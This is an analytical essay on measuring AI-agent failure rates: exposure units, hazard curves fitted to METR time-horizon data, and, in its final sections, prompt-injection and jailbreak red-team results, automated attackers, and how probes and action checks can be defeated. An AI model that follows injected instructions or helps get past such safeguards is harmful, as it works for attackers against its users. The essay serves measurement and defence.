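The case for wall-clock time is that engineering targets use it and people experience harm in real time. If an agent controls the valves in a chemical plant, the people nearby are at risk for every hour it runs, however long an operator would have needed to make the same adjustments. Wall-clock time also reflects that a fast agent can do more damage in a day. To cause no more failures per hour than an agent that completes one task an hour, an agent that completes 120 needs at most 1/120 the failure rate per task.

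The case for human-equivalent time is that most customers want a certain amount of work done and are no worse off if the agent does it quickly. Counting wall-clock hours would also reward slowness. If the developer made the agent wait an hour before delivering each result, the limit per task would become 120 times more lenient, although the agent's work would be the same. Aviation's use of flight hours supports the same choice, because those hours stand in for the distance passengers travel, which is a measure of work done.

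Some safety rules also compare a new system with whatever it replaces. Dong and colleagues mention a French legal principle that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a similar American rule for medical devices. For many AI systems, they consider average human performance a promising benchmark. For their underwater vehicle, the benchmark would be the record of human divers and of people who steer such vehicles remotely, but they warn that data on either may be lacking.

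Using this comparison would change the target as well as the unit. The limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour was meant for aircraft systems, and few people work that reliably. If customer-service staff make a serious mistake once in 10,000 hours, an agent as safe as they are could fail 10⁻⁴ times per human-equivalent hour. Dong and colleagues cite studies of self-driving cars whose targets range from the same safety as human drivers to a hundred times better. A hundred times better than the staff would be 10⁻⁶ per human-equivalent hour.

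Human-equivalent time is better when an agent takes over a fixed amount of work from people, and wall-clock time is better when the agent controls something continuously. Neither works well if the agent is so cheap that customers give it far more work than people ever did. If they give it 120 times as many tasks as people did, an agent that exactly meets the human-equivalent limit would cause 120 times as many failures as people working at that limit would have.

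In that case, the company can avoid using hours by deciding how many failures it would accept in a year and dividing by the number of tasks it expects. The customer-service agent handles 73 million tasks a year. If the company would accept one severe failure in ten years, the limit is 0.1 ÷ 73 million, or 1.4×10⁻⁹ per task. This limit must fall as the number of tasks grows.

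## Checking whether failures are spread evenly over a task

A company often measures its agent's failure rate on short tasks and then wants the rate on longer ones. The easiest method is to scale the rate with length, so that a task with ten times as many steps counts as ten times as risky. This works only if the hazard, the chance of failing in the next step, stays constant however long the task is.

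Suppose an agent fails at 1% of six-minute tasks, and the company plans to give it eight-hour tasks, which are 80 times as long. If its hazard were constant, the agent would complete 0.99⁸⁰ of them, or about 45%. It might complete 81% if its hazard fell as each task went on, or 5% if its hazard rose. Its record on six-minute tasks would be the same in all three cases.

The customer-service agent's failure rates in different units all described the same work. The assumption that failures are spread evenly over a task therefore matters only if the company applies those rates to other work. For example, it might use the rate per query from tasks averaging 12 queries to predict failures in tasks with 50.

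### Three curves for success and length

Let S(t) be the chance that an agent completes a task of length t. The hazard is the speed at which S(t) falls as t grows, divided by S(t) itself:

hazard at t = −S′(t) ÷ S(t)

Researchers have fitted three curves to the results of AI agents. In each, T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

| Curve | Chance of success, S(t) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
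| Exponential | 2^(−t/T) | Constant |
| Weibull | 2^(−(t/T)^k) | Falls if the shape k is below 1, rises if k is above 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)^β) | Falls if the slope β is 1 or less; otherwise rises, then falls |

The 81% and 5% above come from Weibull curves with shapes of 0.7 and 1.3.

T is better known as the 50% time horizon. METR explains how it estimates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length. It then fits a log-logistic curve to each agent's results, and T is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

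The choice of curve hardly matters near 50%, but it matters a great deal for an agent that has to be reliable. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. With a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is the t that solves 2^(−t/T) = 0.99, which is 0.0145 × T, or about 7 minutes. The Weibull curve raises 0.0145 to the power 1/k before multiplying by T, and the log-logistic curve uses (1/99)^(1/β) instead:

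| Required success | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 68 seconds | 92 seconds |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |

At 80%, the longest estimate is less than twice the shortest. At 99%, it is six times the shortest, and at 99.9%, about 17 times.

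### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard was enough to explain METR's early results on 170 tasks. His unit of exposure was the human-minute, so an agent would have the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life. If it had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one day, it would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord explained this by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task.

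A constant hazard implies that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. He did not formally compare the curves, and he called his evidence suggestive.

The people in METR's data did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would have had them completing 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. They completed more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.)

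In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was around 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A Weibull curve has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well as an exponential one, but Ord was convinced because every model's shape parameter was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. If he was right, agents do better on very long tasks than you would expect from their half-life, and worse on very short ones.

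Hamilton's analysis did not settle which curve to use. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull and gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". They also depend on the Weibull's shape parameter, k. In the eight-hour example, changing k from 0.7 to 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 68 seconds to 25.

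### Unequal tasks can look like a falling hazard

METR's curves compare different tasks, rather than successive hours of the same task, so nobody has observed the hazard falling within a task. Ord had noted in a footnote to his first paper that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average over all of them will show a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant.

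An invented example shows why. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 74% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 44% of eight-hour tasks. Read as a single curve, these figures imply that 26% of runs fail in the first hour, but only about 3% of the surviving runs fail in each hour between the fourth and the eighth. The hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant for every task, because nearly all runs on hard tasks have failed by the fourth hour and the later part of the curve describes the easy ones.

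Real tasks are about this uneven. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar result from the retail tasks in a test called τ-bench. GPT-4o completed 61% of these tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been 2%. Failures tend to recur on the same tasks, much as a detector misses the dirty airport sign in all twelve images.

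Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that measuring the curve better cannot solve this. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, some high and some low, or from tasks whose hazards rise. The same is true of any Weibull curve with a shape below 1, so Hamilton's shapes do not show that the hazard falls within tasks.

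A log-logistic slope above 1 is more informative, because no mixture of constant hazards can produce it. The slope is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes is almost exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its slope is about 1.

A company that only wants to know how often its agent will complete two-hour tasks of the same kinds can ignore the distinction and read the answer off the curve. But the distinction matters when the company decides how to organise the work. Suppose it splits an eight-hour job, on which the agent succeeds half the time, into eight one-hour jobs that must all succeed. If the hazard falls within a task, with a Weibull shape of 0.7, each new job starts again at the high early hazard, and the chance that all eight succeed is 27%. If each task has its own constant hazard, the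 chance is still 50%, and the company would gain more by finding out which jobs are hard and giving them to a person.

### What repeated runs can show

Running the same task twice provides the missing information. In the invented mixture, the agent completes 93% of easy four-hour tasks and 6% of hard ones, so two runs both succeed on (0.93² + 0.06²) ÷ 2, or 44%, of four-hour tasks. Single runs of eight-hour tasks succeed at the same rate because, with a constant hazard, two four-hour runs carry the same risk as one eight-hour run, whether the task is easy or hard.

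If the hazard falls within a task, two runs are riskier than one run of twice the length, because the agent has to get through the dangerous opening twice. If the hazard rises, two runs are safer, because neither reaches the dangerous late stage. Zhao turns this into a formula for tasks whose hazards share a Weibull shape k but differ in level:

chance that two runs of length t both succeed = S(2^(1/k) × t)

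With k = 1, completing two runs without failure is as hard as completing one run twice as long. The equivalent single run is four times as long with k = 0.5, and about 1.4 times as long with k = 2. An estimate of 1/k above 1 therefore points to a hazard that falls during the run, and an estimate below 1 points to a hazard that rises.

Zhao applied the formula to two public releases of METR's data, one with 170 tasks and one with 228. No model had a 95% confidence interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so the repeated runs gave no sign of a falling hazard. Many of the intervals for the most capable models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes by Zhao's own fits, were entirely below 1:

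| Runs or tasks compared | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For GPT-5 in the first release, the estimate of 1/k from different batches was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. Two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as one run of a task 1.2 times as long. Taken at face value, this result implies that the hazard rises steeply.

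The formula depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. One is that the runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. If METR launches several runs together and a server problem ruins them all, their results agree more than those of independent runs would, and a constant hazard looks like a rising one. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem, but not the effect of causes that persist from one batch to the next. Zhao looked for extra agreement within batches and found no clear sign of it, but his test would usually have missed a moderate amount.

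The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length, and the choice of which tasks to repeat must not distort that mix. The direction of the result depends on the overall curve being log-logistic, but not on the Weibull shape. The two releases share 155 tasks, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Even if all this holds, the formula may show a rising hazard when the agent's hazard does not rise during a task. Zhao has to assume that a two-hour task begins like a one-hour task, but the formula would give the same result if two-hour tasks were harder from the first minute. Only an experiment that stops the same task at several points could distinguish these two explanations.

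METR's data no longer support the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker, because in the second release it disappears for tasks with measured human times. Either way, a company should not assume that an agent will finish a long task successfully just because it started well.

### METR's latest horizons

METR's longest time horizons are hard to estimate precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR has more often had to guess how long those take people. When METR (2026) announced the 228-task suite, it acknowledged that the suite contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do.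 In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information for the finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

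Even with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would depend on the choice of curve. It would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard, but 6 minutes with the Weibull curve above and 8 with the log-logistic one. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates so far. If it is right, a company could use those horizons to estimate how quickly the 99% horizon is growing, but not how long it is.

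A horizon also needs two conversions before it can be compared with an engineering target. It is measured in human-equivalent hours, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Any unfinished task also counts as a failure, whether or not the agent did serious harm. The hazard rate for harmful failures can follow a different pattern over the task, for example if the agent always sends the payment in the last step.

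A company also can't add up separate tasks to make a long one. METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could work on them in parallel. The customer-service agent runs for a total of 20,000 hours a day, but it starts afresh with each customer, so those hours don't make up one long task.

### Evidence from single steps

Researchers can observe the hazard more directly by scoring each step of a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) analysed 10,664 runs of nine models on artificial tasks where a program could check every answer. In three of the four kinds of task, the model kept account balances, tracked a variable or edited a short string, one instruction at a time. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect each link.

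In the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Accuracy could fall even if the hazard, which counts only first failures, stayed constant. Mittal also found that models rarely recovered after a mistake, so a model that gets a balance wrong at step 5 may report wrong balances at every later step.

The results for whole tasks are better evidence. In the chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with 16. If the hazard were constant, the success rate with 16 links would be 0.87², or 76%. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each length, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. Somebody who had tested this model only on chains of up to eight links would have badly overestimated its success rate on longer ones.

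Across all the tasks, however, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, results were near-perfect up to some length and then collapsed. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the shapes of the curves are more informative than the success rates.

Mittal also projects success on longer tasks. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and predicts 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is only 2%. Mittal probably calculated success separately for strong and weak models and then averaged the results, in which case the strong models account for almost all of the 42%. Average reliability per step therefore predicts success on long tasks poorly when the average covers systems or tasks that differ widely.

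In one of Mittal's comparisons, success fell faster with length when the model had less text to reread but took the same number of steps. Giving all the instructions in a single message made little difference to how fast success fell. On these tasks, the number of steps was a better measure of exposure than the number of tokens.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The hazard may depend more on whether an agent has already made a mistake than on how far it has got. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for this. When GPT-4 edited code with a tool called SWE-agent, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. This comparison can't show that the first failure caused the later ones, since difficult code makes both more likely. The paper also describes a more convincing experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who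 inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work and found that its later accuracy fell.

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making an error, and an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent can't recover from errors, it has about an 11% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, this rises to about 60%.

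The hazard of permanent failure changes over the task, with or without recovery. It is zero in the first step, because an agent has to make an error before the error can ruin the task. It then rises to nearly 3% per step without recovery, but to only about 0.5% with it. A test of the first few steps would miss most of this difference.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using a language model to trace each failure back to its origin. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool detected a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate a hazard, and the instruction to look for the earliest fault may have biased the origins toward the start of the run. Still, a developer has to decide which moment to record,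 because the same runs could suggest a falling hazard if plotted by where errors begin and a rising one if plotted by where they become visible.

### Do errors compound with every token?

An older argument applies the same arithmetic to tokens. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong, and one wrong token spoils the answer, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Long answers would then almost always fail. With e = 1/1,000, the customer-service agent would get through its 7,200 tokens without an error in only 0.07% of tasks.

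Errors may concentrate in a few tokens. Most tokens follow almost automatically from the ones before, such as the end of a long word, while a few involve a real choice, such as the amount of a refund. This is a good reason not to treat every extra token as extra risk. But if the same expected number of errors falls on just 72 of the 7,200 tokens, each of the 72 has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the agent gets all of them right in 0.05% of tasks. A long answer is likely to be correct only if errors are also rare at the important tokens, or if they bunch together in a small share of tasks.

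The stronger reply is that an agent can correct its errors. It may write a faulty line of code, see a test fail and fix the line. Wang and colleagues cite a system that completed a million-step task by dividing it into small parts, checking for errors and taking votes.

METR's time horizons are also evidence against the older argument. Suppose an agent uses a million tokens on a 12-hour task and succeeds half the time. With a constant hazard, its rate of fatal errors must be about seven per ten million tokens. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ can still be right if e counts only the errors that nobody repairs, but the older argument mistakenly uses the rate of all errors.

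### A check before converting

A developer can test for a constant hazard by plotting first failures by their position in the task. The number of failures at each position has to be divided by the number of runs that got that far, because fewer runs reach the later steps. In this invented record of 1,000 runs, the failures look evenly spread until the developer does the division:

| Queries | Runs still going | First failures | Share that fail | Share of disputed refunds that fail |
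|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 5–8 | 880 | 18 | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 9–12 | 562 | 17 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 13–16 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 8.2% |

The hazard appears to quadruple because the mix of tasks changes. The last column shows why the developer also has to plot failures by type of task. All the failures come from disputed refunds, which fail at about 8% in every block of four queries. Other tasks never fail but finish sooner, so disputes grow from a quarter of the runs at the start to nearly all of them at the end. In METR's data, a changing mix could instead make the hazard appear to fall.

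Sorting by type works only if the developer knows which types matter. Repeated runs can reveal differences that nobody has labelled. If 90% of single runs succeed and tasks of the same length are equally hard, two runs should both succeed on about 81% of tasks. If both succeed on nearly 90%, the failures are concentrated in particular tasks, and the developer should look for what those tasks have in common. The developer should do the runs on different days, so that a temporary fault doesn't make both fail. The developer should also keep the tasks that every model or no model can solve. In one of Zhao's calculations, dropping them made a true 1/k of 1 appear to be 1.69.

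The customer-service agent has about 120 serious failures a month, which is enough for a rough plot by type and position in the task. Two or three failures are too few for such a plot, so a developer whose system has that few should report the rate for the tasks observed without scaling it to tasks of other lengths.

Even a good plot justifies conversions only within the range of task lengths it covers. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. It rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who tested only the shorter tasks would have expected the longer ones to be almost as easy.

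The range of tasks tested also has to cover the type of work. Khanal and colleagues gave agents partial credit for the parts of a task they completed. From tasks of under five minutes to tasks of over two hours, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A company that wants to use an agent for eight-hour software tasks therefore needs to test it on some tasks of that type and length.

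## Measuring exposure when someone is trying to cause the failure

Testing an agent on realistic tasks shows how often it fails in ordinary use, but is a poor guide to how often it will fail when somebody chooses inputs to make it fail. An attacker decides how many attempts to make and learns from each one. To predict the harm from attacks, a company has to count attempts, or the time attackers spend, instead of ordinary use.

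### Why the ordinary failure rate stops working

Suppose an agent fails on only one strange input, which turns up once in a billion ordinary tasks. Its failure rate is one in a billion tasks. An attacker who finds that input can send it every time and make the agent fail every time. The attacker's tasks have a different operational profile from everyone else's.

A few attackers can cause most of the harm. The customer-service agent in the running example has four serious failures in 200,000 tasks a day. Suppose attackers add 1,000 tasks a day, each an attempt to steal another customer's refund, and 1% succeed. Serious failures rise from four to 14 a day, although the number of tasks grows by only 0.5%. If the attackers double their attempts, total failures rise to 24 a day. The failures caused by attacks double from 10 to 20, so attempts pass the doubling test and tasks don't.

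Even attempts are only a rough unit of exposure, because attackers learn as they go. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 50 attempts about 5% of the time. If the chance started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points with every attempt, reaching 5% on the fiftieth, the attacker would succeed 73% of the time. A test that stopped after one attempt would find the same 0.1% chance of success in both cases.

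### Units for counting attacks

AI companies mostly test for two kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. The testers, known as red-teamers, attack the system in a set of scenarios, each with a goal such as obtaining a private file. They can report the results in several units:

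| Unit | What testers count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | Hides whether a few scenarios account for the successes |
| Success within k attempts | Share of scenarios where at least one of k attempts succeeds | Covers only attackers who stop at k |
| Share of scenarios ever broken | Scenarios with at least one success by the end of the test | Grows as testers keep trying |
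| Successes per thousand queries | Successes divided by requests to the model, times 1,000 | Ignores the work done between requests |
| Expert hours to first success | Working time until a skilled person succeeds | Depends on the person's skill and tools |

An attempt to cause a failure can take many queries. If each attempt takes 20 queries and 2% of attempts succeed, there is one success per thousand queries. Anyone who mistook this for the success rate per attempt would underestimate that rate by a factor of 20.

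### How 1% can become 63% or stay at 1%

Suppose attackers succeed in 1% of attempts, averaged over 100 scenarios. Their chance of success after several attempts depends on how the weakness is spread over the scenarios:

| Where the weakness lies | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Ten scenarios fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
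| One scenario always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, an attacker who keeps trying becomes more likely to succeed, because each new attempt has the same chance as the last. In the third row, an attacker facing one of the 99 sound scenarios will never succeed, however many times they try. The company's best response in the third row is to fix the one faulty scenario, which removes the whole problem. In the first row, it has to improve the system everywhere or limit the number of attempts.

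If the attempts on each scenario are independent and their chance of success doesn't change, the success rate within k attempts lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the average success rate per attempt. For p = 1% and k = 100, the range is 1% to 63%. An attacker who learns between attempts can exceed the upper limit.

Comparing two systems at a single value of k can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose system A fails on 1% of attempts in every scenario, and system B always fails in 5% of scenarios and never in the others. With one attempt, A looks five times as safe. With six or more attempts, B is safer, and at 100 attempts an attacker succeeds against A in 63% of scenarios and against B in 5%.

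Real results can fall between the extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers of that older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. More than a third of the scenarios withstood 100 attempts, although the first two results alone would have suggested that nearly all would eventually fail.

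### Anthropic's results with repeated attempts

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives prompt-injection results for several numbers of attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran the test, using 1,804 attacks from its public competitions in 37 scenarios. The attackers aimed to cause irreversible harms, such as leaking private data or making payments.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
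|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other companies' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test.

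Fable 5.1 failed in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, so ten attempts are about ten times as likely to cause a failure as one. Rounding makes the increase look only sevenfold in the first row of the table, which would suggest that a few weak scenarios accounted for the failures. If the scenarios were equally weak, the increase would be about tenfold, but five failures are too few to establish that they are.

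The average also covers very different kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when Fable 5.1 was operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it was coding and 0.0% when it was using other tools.

These attacks came from a fixed list. Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios. Shade made 200 attempts on each. In a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic used attacks that had been effective against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario. The last column of this table for Fable 5.1 gives the number of scenarios that would have failed if all were equally weak:

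| Test | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken | If equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 | 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 26 |

The probes are programs that inspect what the agent has read before it acts. They cut the success rate per attempt by about 78% against either attacker. They also cut the number of broken scenarios from 31 to 18 against the weaker attacker, but only from 38 to 36 against the stronger one. The probes would therefore help a lot against an attacker who gets one attempt but very little against a strong attacker who gets 200.

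The stronger attacker, a version of Shade with longer and more varied training, succeeded six times as often per attempt in the same scenarios. A success rate per attempt therefore depends on both the system and the attacker, and a report should name both. Changing the attacker can even reverse a finding about where the system is weak. With the fixed list of attacks, the system was much safer when coding than when operating a computer, but with Shade it was much less safe when coding.

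These rates also describe the whole product, not just Fable 5.1. When safety filters flag certain requests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding test with the stronger attacker and no probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

Comparisons between models also depend on the unit. Against the stronger attacker without probes, Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning failed in 19.47% of attempts, about a third of Fable 5.1's rate. But the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios for Sonnet 5, almost as many as for Fable 5.1. In the computer test, Fable 5.1 failed in two of 2,800 attempts, each in a different scenario, and Opus 5 failed in five, all in the same scenario. Anthropic rightly treats such a small difference as noise.

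A measured failure rate of zero may last only until someone builds a better attacker. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attacks in a coding test. By September, Shade was succeeding in most coding scenarios against newer models. When Anthropic combined the probes with a check on the agent's actions, no browsing attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1,100 attempts. That is a good result against those attacks, but it is weaker evidence about attacks designed to defeat both safeguards.

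### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by an automated red-teamer, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). It failed more often when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The 0.05% figure is hard to interpret without results for larger numbers of attempts, because an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at each scenario could succeed in anywhere from 0.05% to 39% of scenarios, even without learning from earlier attempts. OpenAI describes its later model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

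OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, as VentureBeat reported. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. Both scores are for known attacks, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's results against Shade.

### A safeguard test in hours and queries

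Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to look for jailbreaks, reported its effort in both hours and queries. Its red-teamers spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working attacks on software with publicly known flaws, and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks, and never obtained a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

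They did report 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted use. In four of the other ten sessions, the testers eventually had a working attack, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. The result in either unit depends on which of these count as successes:

| What counts as a success | Number | Per thousand requests | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|
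| Any possible break | 11 | 1.7 | 7 |
| A working attack with a second model's help | 4 | 0.6 | 18 |
| A working attack from Fable 5.1 alone | 0 | 0 | No success in 74 |

The strictest definition suits a company that wants to know what its own model contributes. The second row is more useful to someone worried about attacks on real software, since attackers can use several models. But the 74 hours cover several tasks, so they don't measure how long one expert needs for one attack.

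A second company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. The first company ran a similar number of prompts, but nobody can compare the two efforts without knowing the hours spent.

### Effort or attempts

The argument for counting effort is that many attackers have little time. If a jailbreak takes a skilled person several weeks, most people will give up or do something easier. Hours also include the time an expert spends reading replies and planning, which a count of queries leaves out. Anthropic considers 200 attempts per scenario generous, because real attackers don't know exactly how the target is set up and are more likely to be detected if they keep trying.

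The argument for counting attempts is that software can make them without a person, so an automated attacker is limited by the price of queries and the number the company lets through. If a company closes an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker with one account gets ten attempts and an attacker with 50 accounts gets 500. It would be useful for that company to know how often attacks succeed within ten attempts and within 500, but it would learn little from a measurement in expert hours.

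Hours better measure how hard it is to invent an attack, but once someone has one, attempts better measure how much harm follows. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the first email took 50 expert hours to write, sending the other 999 would take almost no time.

### What an expert hour means when attacks are automated

The testers at Trajectory Labs sent about 88 requests an hour. In an internal Anthropic test, one AI model attacks another with up to 400 calls per run, which would take the human testers about four and a half hours. If an expert spent one hour setting up 100 such runs, the attacking models could make 40,000 calls, or about 450 hours' worth at the human pace, but this would be recorded as one expert hour.

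An expert who failed to break a system in 74 hours of manual work might break it within an hour using better software. The expert might also still fail, because a thousand similar attempts can achieve less than one new idea. An hour of expert work therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of queries. Testers who report hours should also state how many queries they sent, what the test cost and which automated tools they used.

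Automation also moves some of the effort to before the test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that existing red-teaming methods could not keep up with the company's models, so it trained a model to do the work. Like Shade, such an attacker is trained before the test begins. Shade's 200 attempts per scenario leave out everything it tried in training. To compare it fairly with a person who starts from nothing, testers would have to report the training effort too. But an attacker who can download or rent a trained tool doesn't have to train it, so the count that leaves out training may be more realistic.

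### What a borrowed engineering target can cover

Targets such as 10⁻⁷ severe failures per hour assume that nobody is trying to cause the failure. A worn part is no more likely to break when somebody would profit from the failure. A company can still apply such a target to its agent's ordinary use if it states that the target excludes attacks.

To cover attacks as well, the company has to limit the number of attempts. Suppose a bank would accept one stolen transfer in ten years, and its security checks let no more than 10,000 attempts a year reach the agent. The highest acceptable success rate is then 0.1 ÷ 10,000, or 10⁻⁵ per attempt. The competition attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, without extra protection, at 70 times that rate. If the bank can't limit attempts, the attacker decides how many to make, and even a very low success rate per attempt gives no assurance that thefts will stay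 within the bank's limit.

The limit of 10⁻⁵ also holds only against attackers no stronger than the ones in the test. The bank would have to repeat the test whenever better attack tools appear, even if its agent stays the same.

Multiplying failure probabilities is also less reliable when someone is attacking the system. In the FAA's example, a catastrophe requires two faults to coincide by chance. Anthropic's probes and its check on actions work at different points, so an attack has to get past both. But an attacker can search for an input that does, and the chance of success may then be far higher than the product of the two failure rates.

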